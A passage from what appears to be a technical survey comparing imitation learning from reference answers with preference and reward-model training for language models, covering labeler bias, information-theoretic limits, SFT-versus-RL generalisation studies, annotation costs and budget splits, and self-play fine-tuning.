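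Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted rationality coefficient can make up for bias. They simulated people who undervalue later rewards, people who attend mainly to the most intense moment of an experience, and people who overestimate the chance of a good outcome. Fitting the coefficient helped with the first two biases. When a simulated person had both, fitting it reduced the learner's loss from 0.37 to 0.11, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random behaviour. A learner that knew the exact biases reached 0.05.

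Fitting did not help with optimism. For some strong biases, all the candidate rewards explained the person's behaviour about equally well, so no amount of similar data would have identified the right one. A single coefficient can reduce the weight a learner gives to a labeler's judgments, but it can't correct the labeler's particular errors. For the labeler who favors longer drafts, the best fit on drafts with known answers might be a coefficient of zero, which would discard their good judgments along with the bad ones.

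Written answers have biases of their own. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did. Imitating their driving would have produced a car they didn't want, but asking them to compare two driving styles could have revealed their preference. Writers can also lack skill or follow standards that differ from the developer's, as did the forum users who wrote the reference summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used.

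Random mistakes in references do less lasting harm than mistakes the references share. If 5% of employees' replies contain a wrong address, and each wrong address is different, a model that matches those replies perfectly will give a wrong address 5% of the time when it samples its answers, but never if it always gives the most probable address. If the shop has moved and every employee copies the old address from the same template, SFT teaches the model to give the old address every time.

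It therefore helps to know which signal a bias affects. Ghosal and colleagues point out that people with false beliefs about what actions will do give poor demonstrations, but can still compare two finished runs accurately because they can see the outcomes. Similarly, if the shop suspects that labelers favor long replies, it can show them drafts of equal length or rely more on written replies. If employees write long replies out of habit, it can ask them to choose between a long draft and a short one. But if everyone at the shop wrongly believes that customers have 28 days to return a kettle instead of 30, the written replies and the verdicts will contain the same mistake, and someone will have to check the policy.

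## Why does training on preferences often beat imitation if it carries less information?

In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, a 1.3-billion-parameter summariser trained on human feedback beat a supervised model ten times its size, even though each preference judgement holds at most one bit. This was possible because the smaller model was fine-tuned on reference summaries before it was trained on comparisons, so it learned from both.

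The puzzle is harder when two methods receive exactly the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues note that developers can use DPO to directly make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Yet the strongest results usually come from an indirect method that fits a reward model to the verdicts and then trains the policy on its own answers. The second stage adds no new human judgments, so it's unclear where the improvement comes from.

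### Why a reward model can't add information

The data processing inequality, which earlier limited what a shop could learn from 1,000 verdicts, makes the puzzle precise. Let $T$ be the shop's target, $D$ the dataset of comparisons, $\hat r$ the reward model and $\hat\pi$ the final policy, and treat the starting model as fixed. The reward model depends on the target only through the dataset, and the policy only through the reward model. The inequality then gives

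$$I(T;\hat\pi)\;\le\;I(T;\hat r)\;\le\;I(T;D)$$

To see why, count the information in the dataset and the reward model together, in two different orders:

$$I(T;D)+I(T;\hat r\mid D)\;=\;I(T;\hat r)+I(T;D\mid\hat r)$$

On the left, $I(T;\hat r\mid D)$ is zero because someone who already has the dataset learns nothing new about the shop from a model computed from it. On the right, $I(T;D\mid\hat r)$ can't be negative. The reward model therefore holds at most as much information about the target as the dataset does. The same argument applies to the step from reward model to policy, however many fresh drafts the reward model scores.

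The inequality doesn't cover how easily a learner can use the information it has. Similarly, an index helps a reader find things faster even though it adds nothing to the book's contents.

### Two theorems that predict a tie

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the direct and two-stage methods produce the same policy. Their first theorem leaves out the starting policy. It assumes that the reward model can represent exactly those rewards that equal some available policy's log-probability:

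$$r_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Both methods then search the same set of functions for the one that best fits the same verdicts, so they find the same one, $\log\hat\pi$. In the second stage, reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy, which favours spreading probability over many answers. The solution makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

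$$\frac{e^{\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\log\hat\pi(y'\mid x)}}=\hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

The denominator is 1 because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so reinforcement learning produces the same policy as direct fitting.

The second theorem restores the starting policy to the loss and shows that the two-stage method gives the same result as DPO. It also assumes *realizability*, meaning that the network can represent the policies that fit the comparisons best among all possible policies, both with and without the starting policy in the loss. Both theorems require exact optimisation at every stage. Neither requires a large dataset or good coverage, because the comparisons leave a reward model from the same class as unconstrained as the policy on answers that nobody compared.

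The assumption of matching classes is plausible because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint. One would therefore expect a tie in practice.

### What happened on summaries

To test the prediction, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For the direct method, they ran DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the two-stage method, they first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used DPO to train the policy to prefer the highest-ranked summary to the lowest-ranked. Both methods used the same optimiser and settings, so only the pairs differed.

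GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and the two-stage method's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 points higher at every number of human comparisons the researchers tried. A second pass of ordinary DPO over the human pairs didn't close the gap, so extra training steps weren't the cause. A round of the two-stage method also improved policies already trained with DPO on the same comparisons. The researchers suspected that the policy might be exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, so they also calculated the mathematical objective itself, and it had improved too.

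They then considered several explanations. Some researchers think that answers from the current policy are valuable in themselves. But here a reward model trained on the old data supplied all the labels, so it's hard to say what the new pairs contribute. Others point out that DPO has weaker control over how far the policy drifts. Drift probably matters, but both methods here used the same penalty. Song and colleagues' HyPO, which computes the penalty on fresh samples, also still fell short of PPO.

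Redundant data might also make the search easier, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even though the original clues already determine the solution. To check this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts for which the policy wrote new summaries, but the win rate barely changed.

Reward models might instead benefit from a broader mix of texts than policies do. To test this, the researchers replaced the human dataset with a narrower one, in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. The two-stage method still improved the DPO policy.

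The most revealing test compared how well three kinds of reward model predicted the outcomes of held-out comparisons. An ordinary reward model, which scores a whole summary at once, did best. A model that had to express its score as a sum of token log-probabilities did worse, and DPO's version, which also includes the starting policy, did worse still. The ranking was the same when each model had to pick the best of many summaries. Reward models evidently evaluate summaries better than policies do, which still needs explaining because all three models had the same data and checkpoint.

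### Judging can be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that for many tasks judging an answer is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. The reward model then learns a simple standard, and reinforcement learning searches only for a policy that scores well under it. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that wouldn't score well under any simple standard.

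A larger version of the kettle example shows how much this could reduce the information a learner needs. Suppose the shop receives 100 types of question, and a reply to each can include or omit the same five features. There are $32^{100}=2^{500}$ policies, each choosing a combination of features for every type. If the shop wants the same combination throughout, it has only 32 possible standards, so only 32 of the $2^{500}$ policies can be best. A learner that considers only these standards needs 5 bits to identify the best policy, while one that considers every policy separately needs 500. The difference is much smaller in practice because real networks share what they learn between questions.

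A policy's task is also harder because it has to choose tokens before the answer is finished. Under the entropy objective, the score it needs for a possible next token $a$ after the text $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y}e^{r(x,y)}$$

where the sum covers every complete answer $y$ that begins with $s$ followed by $a$. A reward model only has to score one finished answer. The policy's token probabilities have to reflect all the ways the answer could continue. DPO learns these probabilities directly, so writing its loss as a comparison of rewards doesn't remove the difficulty.

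This explanation is consistent with the data processing inequality. The preference for simple standards is an assumption built into the learner. It replaces information the verdicts would otherwise have to supply if the shop's standard is simple, but it may do harm if the standard is complicated.

Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size, and much larger ones did no better.

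### Two tests that remove the advantage

If the two-stage method does better because judging is easier to learn than writing, its advantage should disappear when the two are equally easy. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, so learning to write one should be about as easy as learning to judge it. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. The two-stage method's advantage over DPO shrank to about one point at most.

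They then made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that counts shared words only if they appear in the same order. A judge applying it has to know the reference for every post, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. The two-stage method brought no improvement. Another pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

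Both results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so the pairs cover a larger share of the possible answers, and the methods should also converge under a coverage theory. The pairs also came from GPT-4o, whereas the earlier pairs came mostly from the policies under study or similar models. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model isn't given the reference for a new post. It may just be a poor reward model, and training against one shouldn't help under any theory.

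The experiments rule out extra training steps or a different optimiser as the whole explanation in this setting. The researchers acknowledge that drift, coverage and optimisation could still contribute. The theory also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough comparisons. The gap showed no sign of shrinking, which the researchers attribute to the dataset being far too small. That may be right, but the prediction remains untested.

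Both methods started from SFT and learned from the same verdicts, so these experiments also don't compare preferences with imitation. They show that developers can extract more from a set of comparisons by using a reward model, but they don't test whether an employee's hour is better used judging replies or writing them.

### Does imitation just memorise?

Most studies that compare SFT with reinforcement learning use a correctness check as the reward. The best known is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025). In this study, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B learned a card game in which it had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, the model learned to navigate streets with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current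 rule.

| Task under the new rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were right. Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same amount of computation, but a lot else differed. SFT trained on one ideal answer per prompt from an expert solver. Reinforcement learning trained on the model's own attempts. A program checked each attempt, reported what was wrong and let the model try again.

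Reinforcement learning helped more when the model had more retries. In the text version of the card game, it improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points with one. The researchers also tried SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself, not from its data.

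Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the failure to a different feature of the data: part of the prompt never changed. They reproduced the failure with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT on prompts that always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", two models solved none of the puzzles that renamed them. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompts but scored the answers by the old ones, success rose to 90% or more. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they used the old names regardless of the names in the prompt.

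This is a problem of identifiability. If every prompt about a kettle mentions a 30-day limit and every reference answer repeats it, the data fit the rule "write 30 days" as well as the rule "copy the limit from the prompt". More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish the two rules. Lin and colleagues gave the puzzle moves random names in each training example and explained the names in the prompt. Models trained with SFT on these examples then solved 84 to 92% of the puzzles with unfamiliar names.

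Varied prompts didn't help with harder puzzles, but worked reasoning did. With both, SFT beat reinforcement learning on every test except five-card hands with a Llama model, where SFT scored 23% and reinforcement learning scored 37%. But SFT had an advantage in this comparison, because the worked reasoning came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. The reinforcement-learning baseline was also weak in places. The Llama version solved 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, compared with 99% after SFT.

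### Staying close to the starting model

Chu and colleagues also used a single rule for reinforcement learning, so the frozen prompt doesn't explain why the resulting model coped better with a new rule. Reinforcement learning may have disturbed less of what the model could already do, including following instructions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then measured how much it had forgotten on unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT matched its gains on the new task only by sacrificing those abilities.

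Forgetting correlated closely with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had caused it. For the language models, it accounted for 71%.

Reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting policy because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose the shop's model gives the right return address in one wording 45% of the time and in another 15%, and gets it wrong the other 40%. The nearest policy that is always right drops the wrong answers and keeps the other two in the same ratio, 75% to 25%. Its divergence from the starting policy is $\log_2(1/0.6)$, or 0.74 bits. If the employee always uses the rarer wording, a policy that imitates the employee perfectly is just as accurate, but its divergence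 is $\log_2(1/0.15)$, or 2.74 bits. The extra two bits are about wording, the kind of irrelevant information that makes up most of a reference answer.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the nearest perfect policy, under assumptions that real networks don't fully satisfy. Their theorem defines "nearest" using the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the image experiment.

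Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in using the model's own answers and in pushing down wrong ones. To separate these effects, the researchers compared four methods on the science questions:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's own answers** | 1-0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| **Answers from other models** | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

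SimPO is a relative of DPO that learns from pairs, here a correct answer and an incorrect one. It's the closest any of these SFT studies comes to preference training. Using the model's own answers, rather than the contrast within each pair, prevented forgetting.

Imitation can have the same benefit if its targets are chosen well. When the researchers used SFT to train a model on answers from one that had been through reinforcement learning, the new model forgot no more than the one it imitated. In the image experiment, they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting policy, and a model trained by SFT on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting depended on the distribution of answers the model learned, regardless of the algorithm. In the main comparison, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science,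 both of which write differently from the model being trained. SFT also used only one answer per question, whereas reinforcement learning sampled 64.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, changed the loss but kept the same demonstrations. Their method multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, so unlikely tokens count for less. It outperformed standard SFT on several difficult benchmarks in mathematics, code and tasks with images. Because the demonstrations hold the same information, the gain must come from how the model uses it. The method may teach arbitrary details less well. The digits of an unfamiliar postcode, for example, are unlikely tokens, but they are what the shop most needs the model to learn.

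### More answers per question

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether SFT had done worse only because it had too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per question did about as well on mathematics but worse on the other tasks. But reinforcement learning had sampled eight answers to each question.

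The researchers gradually removed this difference. When SFT received as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on the other tasks. They then added about 98,000 answers with wrong results, which brought the total to the number of attempts in reinforcement learning, and SFT caught up. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the answers came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

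Training on wrong answers surprisingly helped. Hou and colleagues suggest this is because many of those answers contain correct intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets include more of the rarely used solution methods, and that models trained on the larger datasets use those methods more often on other tasks.

Some of the original gap may have come from answer formatting. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, while reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model was probably failing to give its answers in a format that could be scored. This task alone accounts for 3.7 points of the difference in the twelve-task average.

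Differences like these are common throughout the debate. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning, that others stopped training early, and that many studies measure whether a model keeps old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones.

Sometimes the demonstrations contain everything necessary, but in the wrong proportions. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model had to find the product of 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A quarter of the training answers worked it out one multiplication at a time. The rest gave only the result, which is extremely hard for a network to learn to compute in a single step. After about ten million examples, the model could write perfect step-by-step answers,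 but it did so only a quarter of the time. When it always chose the most probable token, it gave only a result and did no better than chance.

Reinforcement learning fixed this almost immediately. If a share $p$ of the model's answers are long and always right, and the short ones are right half the time, then the share of long answers among the correct ones is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

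Training only on correct answers thus raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40% in one round and to 57% in the next. In the experiments, long answers took over once their share passed about a third. The reward only selected a method the model had already learned by imitation, and added no knowledge of multiplication.

A developer who knew which answers were useful could have achieved a similar effect by deleting the short ones before training. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) takes this approach with models that process images and text, filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning.

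### Which results concern comparisons?

Apart from the experiments on summaries, every reinforcement-learning run in these studies used the model's own attempts and a correctness check:

| Study | Source of the answers for SFT | Feedback in the rival method | What the researchers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | No SFT rival; both methods began with SFT | The same comparisons, through a reward model | Comparisons, optimiser, training steps |
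| Chu and colleagues | Expert solver | Correctness check, with retries | Computation |
| Lin and colleagues | Search programs; a model after reinforcement learning | Correctness check | Tasks |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, in the mathematics and science tasks | Correctness check | Prompts |
| Hou and colleagues | A larger model; a model after reinforcement learning | Correctness check | Prompts, then correct answers, then all attempts |
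| Tsilivis and colleagues | Synthetic mixture of long and short answers | Correctness check | Nothing; reinforcement learning came as an extra stage |

Reinforcement learning has beaten SFT in mathematics and card games, but those results are poor evidence about how much a model can learn from comparisons. They relied on correctness checks, which supply new information with every attempt. A reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons can't do that.

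Two results bear on comparisons more directly. The summarisation experiments show that a reward model can learn more from the same preferences than DPO does. The SimPO result suggests that contrasting good and bad answers doesn't preserve the abilities a model already has when other models wrote both answers, although its pairs recorded correctness rather than preference.

None of these studies compared a model trained on verdicts about its own drafts with one trained on reference answers from the same people, with equal effort spent on each. Their tests also tend to measure general skills, many of which the model had before training started. To find out whether comparisons can replace its employees' replies, a shop would have to count the specification details each model gets right, including those the model had no way of knowing, such as the return address.

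## What does each signal cost, and how should a budget be split?

The shop pays people to write reference replies and judge pairs of drafts. A reference that carries five times as much information as a comparison is worse value if it costs ten times as much. Raghavendra and colleagues, who studied how to split such a budget, cite human annotation prices of $0.50 to $1.00 per written example and $0.67 per comparison. For their synthetic mathematics data, they calculated in February 2025 that GPT-4o cost $0.0023 per worked solution and $0.0011 per preference label.

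### Where the usual prices come from

The price of a written example comes from *Dynabench* (2021) and is for natural language inference examples rather than answers. In this task, a worker reads a short text and writes a sentence that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The creators of three datasets privately reported costs of about $0.50, $0.64 and $1.00 per example, including checking. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) puts the writing time at a minute or more per example. An employee who has to look up the returns policy and draft a reply will usually need longer.

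The $0.67 figure is an estimate from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Google Cloud charged about $0.11 per 50 words for classification work, and a Reddit post with two summaries averaged 304 words, which comes to about $0.67 per label. A similar estimate put the cost of a GPT-4 label at $0.06.

The two human prices are for different tasks, so their ratio means little. Raghavendra and colleagues put it between 2:1 and 1:1, but the figures give a range of 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, so the comparison could be the more expensive task.

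Newer figures are higher for human comparisons and much lower for AI labels. According to the RLHF Book, a human preference costs about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than $0.01. In *HRLAIF* (2024), having three people label one pair cost ¥6.3, and having GPT-3.5 label a prompt with nine answers cost ¥0.32. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30 for a human pair and $0.01 to $0.02 for a synthetic one. Its human price is also borrowed, from a 2022 project that spent at least $60,000 on crowd workers who tried to provoke harmful answers from a model.

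The price per label also leaves out wasted data. The RLHF Book describes a small contract for preference data as costing about $500,000 over six weeks, with many of the early batches thrown away because of poor quality. Developers want preferences between responses from the current model, so a delay can make the data outdated. Written reference answers don't depend on the current model, so developers can reuse them to train the next one.

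### How long people take

Labeling times are better evidence than these prices when researchers measured both writing and judging on the same task. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that researches its answers on the web, contractors took about 15 minutes per demonstration and 10 per comparison. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries. Much of the work in a comparison is reading the source text, so the labelers sometimes compared up to three pairs of summaries per passage.

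Experts cost far more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected real work tasks, such as legal documents and financial forecasts, from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. On 220 of these tasks, doing the work took 404 minutes on average and cost $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86, so doing the work cost 4.2 times as much as reviewing an attempt. The comparison is rough because the experts reported their own times for doing the work, while software recorded the review times.

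An expert can also make a reference by reviewing a model's draft and starting again if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that this would have cut the cost by a factor of 1.18 with GPT-5, whose drafts beat the expert's own work 39% of the time. They assume that all the remaining drafts need a complete rewrite. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) replaces that assumption with a range, from a trivial fix to a complete rewrite, and finds that the expert would work between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast. Even with instant drafts, the speedup couldn't exceed about 3.7, because the expert still has to review them.

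### The same people writing and judging

The book-summary project compared the two signals using the same trained labelers for both, which the studies of imitation and reinforcement learning had not done. The researchers trained versions of a 6-billion-parameter model by SFT on about 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 human summaries of short book passages. For the versions trained on 5,000 and 10,000 summaries, they then collected about the same number of comparisons between each version's own summaries and ran reinforcement learning.

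The model did about as well with 5,000 summaries and 5,000 comparisons as with 10,000 summaries, and significantly better with 10,000 of each than with 20,000 summaries. A comparison took a third as long as a summary, so the mixed datasets needed a third less labeler time. For example, 5,000 summaries and 5,000 comparisons took as much time as 6,667 summaries.

This is good evidence that comparisons are worth buying once a model has learned from several thousand demonstrations. It doesn't show that comparisons can replace the first 5,000 demonstrations, because every version started with those. The labelers rated overall quality, so their ratings don't measure how many specification details each model got right.

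### Splitting a budget across four tasks

Raghavendra and colleagues compared splits in over 1,000 fine-tuning runs on Llama and Qwen models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Budgets went up to 20,000 examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none were demonstrations for SFT. The rest were comparisons for DPO, which always came after any SFT.

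Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. The best share of comparisons rose with the budget, often to three-quarters. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. In mathematics, though, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone. The patterns were similar with KTO, a method that can learn from answers marked individually as good or bad.

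One likely reason for the shift is that later demonstrations repeat earlier ones. A second correct reply about the kettle adds no information about the five features, but a comparison can still show which flaws matter most. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

These shares are percentages of examples, not of spending. In a dataset with one demonstration for every three comparisons, demonstrations take 40% of the budget if each costs twice as much as a comparison, and 58% at the GDPval ratio of 4.2:1. A developer can therefore follow the advice to buy mostly comparisons and still spend most of the budget on demonstrations.

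To see how prices affect the best split, Raghavendra and colleagues rescaled their results for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following. They assumed that a demonstration costs 10, 5, 2, 1 or 0.2 times as much as a comparison. If it costs five times as much, the price of 2,000 demonstrations also buys 10,000 comparisons, or 1,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. Under most price ratios, spending more on comparisons after some initial SFT gave better results. Spending mainly on SFT was better only with small budgets or when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

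They ignored the cost of training, which is reasonable for human data but less so for AI labels. At their figures of $1.75 an hour for a processor and about an hour for 10,000 examples, training costs about $0.0002 per example, around a sixth of the price of a GPT-4o preference label.

### Why comparisons alone failed at mathematics

Without any SFT, DPO improved small models little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO improved results by 15 to 20% on mathematical tests such as GSM8K.

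The researchers looked at 50 answers by hand to find out why. One problem asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The table gives a Llama 8B model's answer to this problem after each kind of training, with the average length of all 50 answers:

| Training | Answer to the boots problem | Average length |
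|---|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working | 289 characters |
| 1,000 demonstrations | $94, in the right format but with a wrong step | 426 characters |
| 10,000 comparisons | No answer; the same meaningless line over and over | 568 characters |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | $104, in the right format | 446 characters |

The untrained model often gave only an answer, even when instructed to write numbered steps. Training on comparisons alone made it more likely to write several steps, but it didn't learn the required format or become much more accurate. It learned the format from a small number of demonstrations, and comparisons could then improve its reasoning within that format.

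Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes it hard to reach a style that the model rarely uses. Weakening the penalty improved the mathematics results slightly, which supports this explanation.

Another reason may be how the pairs were made. A Llama model already trained on 1,000 worked solutions wrote the candidates, so both answers in a pair would usually have shown their working. The pairs therefore rarely compared a worked solution with a bare number. DPO depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can succeed on such a pair without making either more likely than a bare number. SFT directly raises the probability of starting with "Step 1".

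This doesn't make SFT essential for every method. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have improved a pretrained model's reasoning by reinforcement learning without SFT. Reinforcement learning samples new attempts during training, so it can reward a rare format whenever the model uses it, which training on a fixed set of pairs can't do.

### What a count of examples hides

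A preference example contains two written answers as well as a verdict, so these experiments don't isolate what the verdicts contributed. In mathematics, the model that wrote the candidate answers for the pairs had been trained on worked solutions, and GPT-4o had each problem's reference answer when it scored the candidates for format and correctness. In the helpfulness task, judgments also determined which answers served as demonstrations. The researchers used the highest-rated answer to each prompt for SFT and paired it with the lowest-rated one for DPO.

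CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, came closer to separating the texts from the contrast between them. Annotators compared two long answers, marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. People compared the resulting models' answers, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores:

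| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the finished rewrites | 1377 |
| Plain comparisons of two answers | 1465 |
| The same SFT, then pairs of original and finished rewrite | 1612 |
| The same SFT, then a pair for each step of the rewriting | 1634 |

Training on the finished rewrites as demonstrations did not improve the model, but training on them paired with the originals improved it greatly. The contrast between rewrite and original therefore mattered, as in the delta-learning experiments. The scores are imprecise because they come from only 263 human comparisons.

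Collecting the extra information also took little extra time. A plain comparison took 419 seconds, and marking the passages as well took 455, or 9% longer. Labelers reported a similar increase for stating what an improvement was worth to them. Explaining reasons aloud can take much longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a judgment of a chatbot's reply took just under a minute, and a spoken account of the reasons added about five minutes.

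Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic pairs bought with the same amount of money. They trained models with SFT on the winning answers, then with DPO on the same pairs, and used an AI judge to measure how often the trained models beat a reference answer. At $1,000, the budget bought 769 human pairs, and models trained on the best human helpfulness data scored about the same as before training. Synthetic pairs gave most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars. At $13,000, human helpfulness data overtook synthetic pairs for two of the three models, but human summarisation data never caught up.

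Training on a small human dataset could make a model worse. Qwen 2.5 7B won 41% of summarisation contests before training and 20% after training on 230 human pairs. It needed about 6,000 pairs, at an estimated cost of $7,800, to recover its original win rate.

The results don't show that AI verdicts are better than human ones, because the texts also differed. The human summarisation pairs contain summaries from a project published in 2020, while a newer model that had already been through SFT wrote the summaries in the synthetic pairs. The penny or two for a synthetic pair doesn't include the cost of that model's training data.

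The accounts also show that judging can cost more than writing. Generating the helpfulness conversations and their candidate replies cost $15.56, and labelling them cost $1,052.67. Banerjee and colleagues used a larger model as the judge and took 32 votes on each pair, but even one vote per pair would have cost about twice as much as writing the pair.

### The cost of a useful bit

To compare the two signals, the shop can divide the price of each by the information it provides about the target $T$:

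$$\text{cost per useful bit}=\frac{\text{price}}{I(T;\,\text{signal})}$$

A correct reply about the kettle provides 5 useful bits, and a comparison between drafts that differ in one feature provides $1-h(e)$, where $e$ is the labeler's error rate. If a reference costs $p_R$ and a comparison $p_C$, the reference is the better buy when

$$p_R<\frac{5\,p_C}{1-h(e)}$$

If each comparison costs $0.67, the reference answer is the better buy up to $3.35 when the labeler never errs, and up to about $17.75 when the labeler errs a quarter of the time.

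The table applies this to five cases. It uses the prices quoted above, except for a specialist's reply, which is set at $30. The specialist's price for a verdict is calculated from that $30 using the GDPval ratio.

| Who does the work | Price of a reference | Price of a verdict | Error rate of verdicts | Reference, per useful bit | Verdict, per useful bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee writes and judges | $1.00 | $0.67 | 25% | $0.20 | $3.55 |
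| Specialist writes, employee judges | $30 | $0.67 | 25% | $6.00 | $3.55 |
| Specialist writes and judges | $30 | $7.15 | 0% | $6.00 | $7.15 |
| Employee writes, AI model judges | $1.00 | $0.01 | 25% | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| AI model writes and judges | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | 0% | $0.0005 | $0.0011 |

When a specialist is expensive, comparisons are a better choice than references only if someone cheaper can judge them. If the specialist has to both write and judge, the reference still costs less per bit, even if every verdict is correct. Employees may also be poor judges of work they couldn't do themselves. Once their error rate rises a little above 30%, the specialist's reference costs less per bit again.

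These figures understate the cost of comparisons because they assume pairs that differ in exactly one feature. When only 1% of drafts mention the free postage label, the thousand random pairs needed to settle that one feature cost $670. Verdicts on the 20 or so pairs that differ on the label would cost about $13, but the shop could pick those pairs out only if it knew to look for the label. An AI judge at a cent per verdict could compare all thousand pairs for $10, so the shop wouldn't need to filter them first.

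But without information about this shop's policy on labels, the AI judge's verdicts reflect what customers or writers generally prefer, and they may provide no useful bits, whatever they cost. The shop can give the judge a list of requirements or an employee's reply to judge by. The verdicts then can't contain more about the shop's particular wishes than that document does, and the price of the comparisons should include the cost of writing it.

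## How can a reference's information be kept while training by reward or preference?

An AI judge that uses an employee's reply as a reference can pass on information from it, but how much reaches the model depends on how training uses the reply. A developer can put the whole reply into a comparison, grade drafts against it, break it into a checklist, or state the principle behind it. Each method keeps less of the employee's wording than the one before, and can also lose details such as the return address.

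### The reference as the winner of a pair

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed SPIN, which keeps the whole text of the reference. A model that has already been through SFT writes its own answer to each prompt in the dataset and is then trained to prefer the reference to that answer. Nobody has to judge the pairs, because the reference is always the preferred answer. In the next round, the updated model writes new answers to compare with the references.

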